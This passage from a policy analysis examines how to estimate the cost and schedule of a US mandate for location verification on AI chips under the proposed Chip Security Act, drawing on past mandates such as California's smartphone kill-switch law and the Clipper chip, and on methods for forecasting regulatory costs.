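California's smartphone law had a much shorter schedule. The governor signed it on 25 August 2014, and it applied to phones made from 1 July 2015, ten months later. New phones sold in the state had to let their owners disable them remotely after a theft, although owners could switch the feature off, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's New Kill Switch Law Targets Smartphone Thieves* (2014). The law exempted models introduced before 2015 if their makers could not reasonably re-engineer them, according to the California Senate's *SB 962* (2014).

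The bill had failed in the state senate that April. Opponents argued that manufacturers were already installing such locks, according to Westside Today's *Cell Phone Kill Switch Bill Dies in State Senate* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *California passes smart phone 'kill switch' law* reported that the wireless industry also feared separate state laws would force manufacturers to make a different phone for each state. Apple, Google, Samsung and several other large companies later dropped their opposition, according to Government Technology's *California to Vote on Smartphone Kill Switch Again*.

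Phone manufacturers avoided the cost of making separate models for California. They said that most phones sold anywhere in the United States would meet the state's kill-switch standard, according to CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015).

Neither the manufacturers nor the state published an engineering cost before or after the law took effect. The best-known figure from the debate, $3.4 billion a year, was a forecast of how much such legislation would save. The ten-month schedule is a poor guide to how long a new lock takes to build, because much of the work was done before the law passed. The schedule is more relevant to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which was running on customers' machines before anyone had to use it.

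### Why some mandates were late

| Mandate | Adopted | Main deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap capability | October 1994 | October 1998 | Deployment still delayed in April 2004 |
| Precise phone location | 1996 | October 2001 to begin | 57% of call centres could locate callers by March 2006 |
| Digital tuners | August 2002 | July 2007 for the last sets | FCC moved the deadline forward to March 2007 |
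| Anti-theft locks | August 2014 | July 2015 | Manufacturers said most US phones would comply |

The two late mandates required many separate organisations to change connected networks, while the other two required manufacturers to change their own products to meet a fairly clear standard. Four cases are too few to prove that this explains the difference, but it fits the auditors' accounts of disputes over requirements, funding and coordination.

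As with televisions and smartphones, a few companies design nearly all AI chips, and each can update its own firmware. The wiretap case is a closer match for the stages that involve the government, such as defining an acceptable mechanism and deciding what happens when a check fails.

### Studies of forecast and actual costs

Economists have compared forecasts with outcomes for many more regulations, mostly those that protect the environment or workers. The best-known study is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000). In the working-paper version, the forecast of total cost was too high for 12 of 25 rules and too low for 6.

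Later research found a similar pattern. In each of ten surveys completed by 2011, cost forecasts exceeded later estimates in more than half of cases. The surveys cover different industries, regulators and periods, so an average across them means little. The "actual" costs are often estimates too, because companies rarely record the cost of complying with a single rule separately.

A forecast can overestimate total cost even if it gets the price of the technology right. Harrington and colleagues traced many of the errors to quantities. Regulators had trouble predicting what companies would have done without the rule, and some companies did not comply. If a regulator expects 1,000 factories to spend $1 million each but only 600 comply, the total is $600 million instead of $1 billion, even though the forecast for each factory was right. The rule also achieves less than expected. Similarly, a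 chip mandate could cost less than forecast because smugglers ignored it.

When forecasts of the cost per unit were too high, unexpected innovation was an important reason, especially for rules that gave companies a financial incentive and let them choose the method. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) similarly concludes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's review of its mercury rule that flexibility about methods may lower costs. It also notes that many regulations include escape hatches in case costs are much higher than expected. The June 2026 text has both features, since it accepts audits, company statements or pings and allows waivers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, said it opposed California's smartphone law because the law mandated a specific technical solution.

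*Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper prepared for the White House budget office, lists problems in the cost forecasts of four federal agencies. The agencies often relied on confidential figures from the companies they regulated, which had an incentive to exaggerate costs, and extrapolated from very small samples. They also often included the cost of measures that earlier rules already required.

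These findings do not justify lowering every estimate for AI chips. The studies mainly tested forecasts by government agencies, which often depended on industry data. The lowest figures for location verification come from researchers who favour it, and may be too low. In the tuner case, the supporters' consultants gave the lowest forecast and the opponents' trade group the highest, while Motorola and Thomson, which knew the components, came closest. No individual chipmaker has published an equivalent figure for AI chips.

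### How far the cases carry over to AI chips

Tuners became cheap because factories made them by the million. Americans were buying more than 25 million televisions a year in 2002, whereas the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips in total in August 2026. More importantly, parts make up only a small share of the likely cost of a chip security feature. In the earlier example, a new circuit cost $355 a chip, of which $5 was for added silicon and testing. Cutting that $5 by 80 per cent would save only $4, or about 1 per cent of the total. Making more chips would reduce the $50 of engineering per chip, but not the $300 that came from a 1 per cent slowdown.

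An extra $200 could double the price of a small television in 2002, but it would add about 0.7 per cent to the price of a $30,000 AI chip. The argument that a modest feature would make the product unaffordable is therefore much weaker for AI chips.

Other differences make the past cases too favourable a guide to AI chips. Before the tuner mandate, broadcasters told the FCC that no manufacturer would voluntarily add tuners to most of its sets, for fear that rivals would leave them out and charge less. The mandate removed that problem by applying to every manufacturer selling televisions in the United States. An American rule for exported AI chips would not bind a Chinese chipmaker selling to the same foreign customer, so the four cases provide no evidence about sales lost to foreign rivals.

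The owner's motives may be the most important difference between these mandates and one for AI chips. Someone calling an ambulance wants the phone to report its location, and the victim of a theft wants the lock to work. Most television buyers had no reason to remove a tuner they did not use. Some owners of AI chips, by contrast, would gain a great deal if the security feature failed, and they would have the chip for years. The costs of the four earlier mandates did not include defences against a product's own buyer, so they are most comparable to the cost of a basic location check that assumes an honest owner.

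### The Clipper chip and other abandoned plans

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves, even if the chip's owner objected. Private buyers could choose whether to use the chip, but the government hoped that its own purchases would make it a common standard.

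In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the Clipper chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Every call carried a field that identified the chip's key to investigators, and the receiving chip verified this field with a checksum of only 16 bits. A false field would pass about once in 65,536 attempts, and a computer could make those attempts automatically. The government had abandoned the Clipper plan by 1996.

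The Clipper chip has no final cost to compare with a forecast because its manufacturer never supplied a mass market, and the government never had to correct the chip's flaw in millions of telephones or run the key escrow service at full scale. Any list of completed mandates omits such cases, which creates survivorship bias. If legislators tend to drop the plans that prove most expensive or least secure, the remaining ones will make forecasts look too pessimistic.

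Suppose governments propose ten mandates and forecast that each will cost $100 a unit. Five would actually cost $50, and the other five would cost $200. The average actual cost would be $125, so the forecasts are too low by 20 per cent. If the governments abandon four of the expensive mandates, the remaining six cost $75 on average. A researcher who studied only those six would conclude that the forecasts had been a third too high.

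## How the estimates could be narrowed

Past mandates show how wrong a forecast can be, but they can't supply the numbers that are missing for AI chips. Chipmakers already know how many hours their engineers spent on similar features, and data-centre owners know how often their servers lose contact with outside networks. Tests lasting from a few months to about two years could supply many of the other numbers.

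The US Government Accountability Office's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020), written for large federal programmes, sets out a 12-step method for turning such information into an estimate. The steps include defining the programme, breaking it into tasks, collecting data, calculating a total, testing how much each assumption affects that total and putting a range around it. The guide also recommends updating the total as real costs come in and comparing it with an independent estimate. No published estimate for a chip security feature goes through all of these steps.

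### Defining the feature

Estimators could start by specifying the mechanism, the chips it covers and the attacker it must withstand. The phrase "location verification for AI chips" specifies none of these. A more useful definition would be a firmware update that lets Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips respond to a landmark server. It would also require that a smuggler without a laboratory cannot fake the responses, and that the system wrongly flags at most one data centre in 100 each year.

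Changing any part of that definition changes the cost. If the attacker is a state laboratory, the feature may need new silicon, which would lengthen the project from months to years. If the rule also covers AMD's and Google's chips, those companies have to write their own firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the report of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, lists cost, effect on operations and lead time as open challenges for all the security features discussed there. It also notes that chip designs and network layouts differ between AI developers, so a figure for one company's data centres may not apply to another's.

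The definition should also state what counts as a failed check. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, so a silent chip may be in storage. Flagging a chip after one day of silence would lead to many more investigations than flagging it after three months, even though the firmware would be the same.

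Inspections need an equally exact definition, because their timing affects the price. The Chip Security Act would accept "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal experience, argued in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, because owners could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit. Inspectors can combine several scheduled visits in one trip, whereas surprise visits may require staff based nearby.

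### A schedule with three values for each task

The next step is to list the tasks, including those outside the engineering team. CSIS mentions export compliance, audits, incident response plans, and coordination between legal, engineering and sales staff. The published firmware estimates have no separate figure for any of these.

People who know the work then give a low, likely and high value for each task. The values below, in months, are invented to show the method for a firmware feature.

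| Task | Low | Likely | High | Mean | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.17 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Development | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4.33 | 1.00 | 19% |
| Security review | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3.17 | 0.83 | 13% |
| Rollout to customers | 1 | 3 | 12 | 4.17 | 1.83 | 63% |
| Total | | 12 | | 13.83 | 2.30 | 100% |

The last columns use two common approximations from project planning:

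mean = (low + 4 × likely + high) ÷ 6

standard deviation = (high − low) ÷ 6

For rollout, the mean is (1 + 12 + 12) ÷ 6, or 4.17 months. The likely values add up to 12 months, but the means add up to 13.8, because each task can run late by more than it can finish early. A manager who promises delivery in 12 months has only about a one-in-five chance of meeting that deadline.

When tasks are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The variances here total 5.31, so the standard deviation of the total time is 2.3 months. Rollout accounts for about 63 per cent of the variance, so the largest uncertainty is how quickly customers install the update.

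In practice, the tasks would probably not be independent. If the Commerce Department issues a vague rule, engineers take longer to write the specification, build the wrong thing, repeat the security review and answer customers' questions about what the rule means. Delays in some tasks are then less likely to be offset by early finishes in others. The next table shows the effect for different correlations between the tasks, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they all run early or late together. It assumes the total follows a bell curve, which probably understates the risk of a long delay.

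| Correlation between tasks | Standard deviation | Range with an 80% chance of containing the result | Chance of taking more than 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 months | 10.9 to 16.8 months | 4% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 months | 9.5 to 18.1 months | 11% |
| 1 | 4.2 months | 8.5 to 19.2 months | 16% |

The mean is 13.8 months in every row, so it doesn't show the fourfold difference in the risk of a serious delay.

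People also tend to set the high value too low. Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses (*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, 1994). On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as it could, and they took 56. In the invented schedule, raising the high value for rollout from 12 to 18 months adds a month to the mean and, if the tasks are independent, increases the standard deviation from 2.3 to 3.2 months.

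Some tasks can overlap, which saves time but introduces another source of error. If the firmware and the landmark servers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready by June, the chance that both are ready by then is 64 per cent.

### Comparing the result with past projects

An estimate built from a list of tasks can leave out work the estimator didn't foresee. Reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, corrects for this by using the results of similar projects. The estimator measures how far those projects' costs and schedules departed from their forecasts and adjusts the new forecast accordingly.

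Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied 1,471 IT projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). The average cost overrun was 27 per cent, but one project in six overran by 200 per cent on average. The average overrun would raise the first-year cost of the firmware team in the earlier example from $4.8 million to $6.1 million, and a 200 per cent overrun would raise it to $14.4 million. These adjustments are rough, because most of the projects were far larger than a firmware update and many replaced whole business systems.

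Closer comparisons are scarce, and the estimate depends on which one is used. Caliptra's designers published version 1.0 of their security block within two years of announcing it, while OpenTitan took more than five years to reach production. For firmware, the best comparison is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia made compulsory for some foreign customers at least 13.5 months after the first private demonstrations. That is close to the invented schedule's mean only by coincidence, and those customers still had to install the software.

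When estimators lack comparable projects, they can question experts in a structured way. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes a method in which experts give each unknown a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The experts also give ranges for test questions whose answers the organisers already know, and those who do well get more weight. For chip security, a test question might be how many engineer-years a completed firmware project took. An expert whose ranges contain only four of ten answers is almost certainly overconfident, since someone with accurate ranges would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries.

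An estimator should count independent calculations rather than publications. CSIS gives the same figures for firmware and landmark servers as IAPS's researchers do. Finding these figures in several reports adds no evidence, because none of the reports shows a separate calculation.

### Which new evidence to buy first

The most useful evidence concerns the inputs that affect the result most. In the invented schedule with independent tasks, knowing the rollout time exactly would reduce the standard deviation from 2.3 to 1.4 months, while knowing the development time exactly would reduce it only to 2.1. In the earlier example of a security circuit costing $355 a chip, doubling the engineering budget would add $50 a chip, but doubling the slowdown from 1 to 2 per cent would add $300.

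The ranking below is for a first rule that requires no new hardware. If a law required new silicon, the test chip would move from last place to first.

| Rank | Evidence | Unknowns it reduces | Who could obtain it | How incentives could bias it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineering hours and failure rates from deployed tools | Firmware cost, installation time and false alarms | Nvidia, or BIS through a reporting rule | Nvidia could charge ordinary maintenance work to security, or leave out embarrassing failures |
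| 2 | A paid pilot on several chip types | Rollout time, accuracy and customers' workload | BIS, working with chipmakers and data centres | Cooperative owners are the likeliest to volunteer, and firms selling verification want it to succeed |
| 3 | Review by engineers with no stake | Whether existing chips are secure enough | A standards agency or national laboratory | Reviewers may own chip shares, want industry jobs or favour their own designs |
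| 4 | Confidential filings to BIS | Labour, schedules and suppliers' prices | BIS | Companies may exaggerate costs to weaken a rule, or understate them to win one that suits their product |
| 5 | A test chip | Added area, power use and resistance to physical attack | A research agency, university or chipmaker | Designers may choose an easy circuit or an outdated manufacturing process |

#### Records from deployed tools

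Researchers could start with Fleet Intelligence's records because Nvidia has already paid to produce them. Eastland reported that the software can track processors for US government audits, so auditors could compare the locations it reports with what they find on site. To isolate the engineering cost, Nvidia would have to separate the hours spent on location and attestation from those spent on dashboards and alerts.

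Large samples are especially useful for measuring rare errors. If n independent trials produce no false alarms, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95 per cent confidence. Finding no false alarms across 100,000 GPUs would therefore put the rate below about one in 33,000. But GPUs in the same building share a network, so a single firewall fault could stop them all from communicating. For network faults, the number of data centres therefore matters more than the number of chips. Showing that at most one data centre in 100 has such a fault each year would take a year without one at about 300 data centres.

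BIS may not receive these records automatically. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' June 2026 text, the final rule "may include" a duty to report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still where it should be. Under the March committee version that Rehman quoted, the rule had to include it. If the Commerce Department omits it, officials will have to request failure data separately or rely on what chipmakers volunteer.

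#### A paid pilot

A pilot could cover cases that Nvidia's customers may not represent, such as older chips, other companies' processors and data centres with strict firewalls. The organisers should choose the sites themselves and publish their definition of success before the trial starts. They should also pay a separate team to try to fake a location, since a trial with only honest owners would not test whether smugglers could do the same.

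A trial at 30 data centres might take 80 hours of staff time at each, or 2,400 hours in total. At the hourly cost of a BIS official, that is about $288,000, excluding firmware and servers. Even if no data centre failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 10 per cent. The trial would therefore be a poor measure of rare faults, though it would show how long installation takes and how much work it creates.

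#### Independent review

Engineers could help settle whether location checks need new silicon by trying to extract a key from an existing chip or make it run altered firmware. Five engineers paid $400,000 a year each would cost about $1 million for six months, plus equipment. If they succeeded, it would show that firmware alone is not enough against an opponent with similar resources. Failure would be weaker evidence that firmware is enough, because a better-funded team might succeed.

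CSIS recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a feasibility review before any mandate, partly to separate usable technology from start-ups' unproven claims. NIST has relevant expertise and would be independent of the chipmakers, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which would write the rule. A second review, commissioned by Congress, would check NIST's assumptions. Reviewers in both would need access to confidential chip designs and should disclose their investments and previous employers.

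#### Confidential filings

Companies may disclose more if competitors cannot read what they submit. The June text would apply the confidentiality protections in existing export law to the Act. Even so, a company's answer may depend on who is asking. For example, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) contrasts Nvidia's reported private remarks with its trade group's public doubts.

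Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate their estimates even if their answers were confidential, because the Secretary of Commerce could waive requirements that place an "undue burden" on American competitiveness. BIS could reduce this bias by asking for timesheets and invoices from completed projects instead of forecasts. It could also ask chipmakers, their suppliers and former employees the same questions, and investigate large differences between their answers.

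#### A test chip

A test chip ranks last because it takes the longest and a rule that requires only firmware changes doesn't need one. The chip could be made on an older manufacturing process, which has much cheaper masks, and still be good enough to find logic errors and measure how much work verification takes. It would not reliably show how well a modern processor resists physical attacks, because the modern processor's smaller features are harder to alter.

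A test chip containing only the security circuit cannot show how much the circuit would slow a complete GPU. To estimate the slowdown, designers would have to combine measurements from the chip with a simulation of the GPU running real workloads. The test would still replace some guesses about area, power and labour with measurements.

### The study ordered by the Chip Security Act

The June text is still the best available guide to the Act's final terms. It would require a report on mechanisms for the first rule within 210 days and a broader study of possible enhancements within two years. The Secretary would repeat that study annually for three more years.

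The early report would include an analysis of costs and recommend mechanisms that are "technically feasible" and "cost-effective". Its recommendations would limit what the first rule could require. A high cost estimate would have more influence under the June wording than under the March version that Rehman quoted, which required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". If the Act took effect on 1 January 2027, the report would be due on 30 July. A six-month pilot would leave about a month for preparation and analysis.

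The later study would examine the "feasibility, reliability, and effectiveness" of ways to prevent tampering, and of any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The House text lists what the study must analyse for these methods:

- "the potential costs associated with implementing each method", including "the potential impact of the method on the performance" of the chips and "the potential for the introduction of new vulnerabilities";
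- the potential benefits for compliance with export law, detecting and deterring diversion, and owners' management of their stock;
- how susceptible each method is to tampering;
- "the expected costs to implement at-scale methods to tamper with, disable, or manipulate" the chips, or to get around the protection in some other way.

An estimate of the attacker's costs would be particularly useful. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 million developing an attack and $500 applying it to each chip. The attack would cost $50,500 per chip if used on 100 chips, more than the price of a $30,000 chip, but only $1,000 per chip if used on 10,000. The same protection might therefore stop a small smuggler but not a large one.

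The study might not cover disabling mechanisms or workload verification, which means checking what a chip is computing. The 2025 bill, in an excerpt from the House Select Committee on China, mentioned both workload verification and modifying illicitly acquired chips. The June text mentions neither, although the Secretary could include either as another appropriate method. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required the study to examine whether methods were scalable. The June text makes scalability a goal of the consultations on the first rule but does not require the later study to examine it. Officials could therefore judge a method in that study from a small trial, without estimating what it would take to support millions of chips.

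The study would not have to estimate development time either. The Secretary must provide "a roadmap for the timely implementation" of enhancements, if applicable, but a roadmap can list dates without showing how likely anyone is to meet them. The June text does not require low and high estimates, a breakdown of who pays, or a comparison of earlier forecasts with actual costs. The yearly updates would be a good place for that comparison. The Secretary could also put some findings in a classified annex, where outside engineers could not check them.

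Lost sales might also remain uncertain. The Act would require a separate yearly assessment of foreign chips' competitiveness, but not an estimate of how many customers leave because of a security feature. CSIS considered strategic risk a bigger concern for chipmakers than technical cost. It cited a July 2025 case in which Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. Officials could compare orders from overseas cloud companies that must use Fleet Intelligence with orders from those that don't have to. While chips are scarce, sales alone would not show the effect, because another buyer would take any chips that a customer refused. Cancelled orders and customers' purchases from rivals would be better measures.

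The June text sets aside no money for a pilot or test chip. The Congressional Budget Office expected the ten additional BIS employees to prepare the required reports alongside their other work. Their total cost of $12 million is less than a third of the price of a leading-edge mask set. Unless another agency or a company pays for tests, the study will probably depend on existing data and industry submissions.

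Any hardware tests would also have to start early, because designing a new circuit and getting the first wafers back takes roughly 9 to 23 months under the earlier estimates. A project that took 23 months would need to begin within a month of enactment to produce even its first measurements before the two-year deadline.
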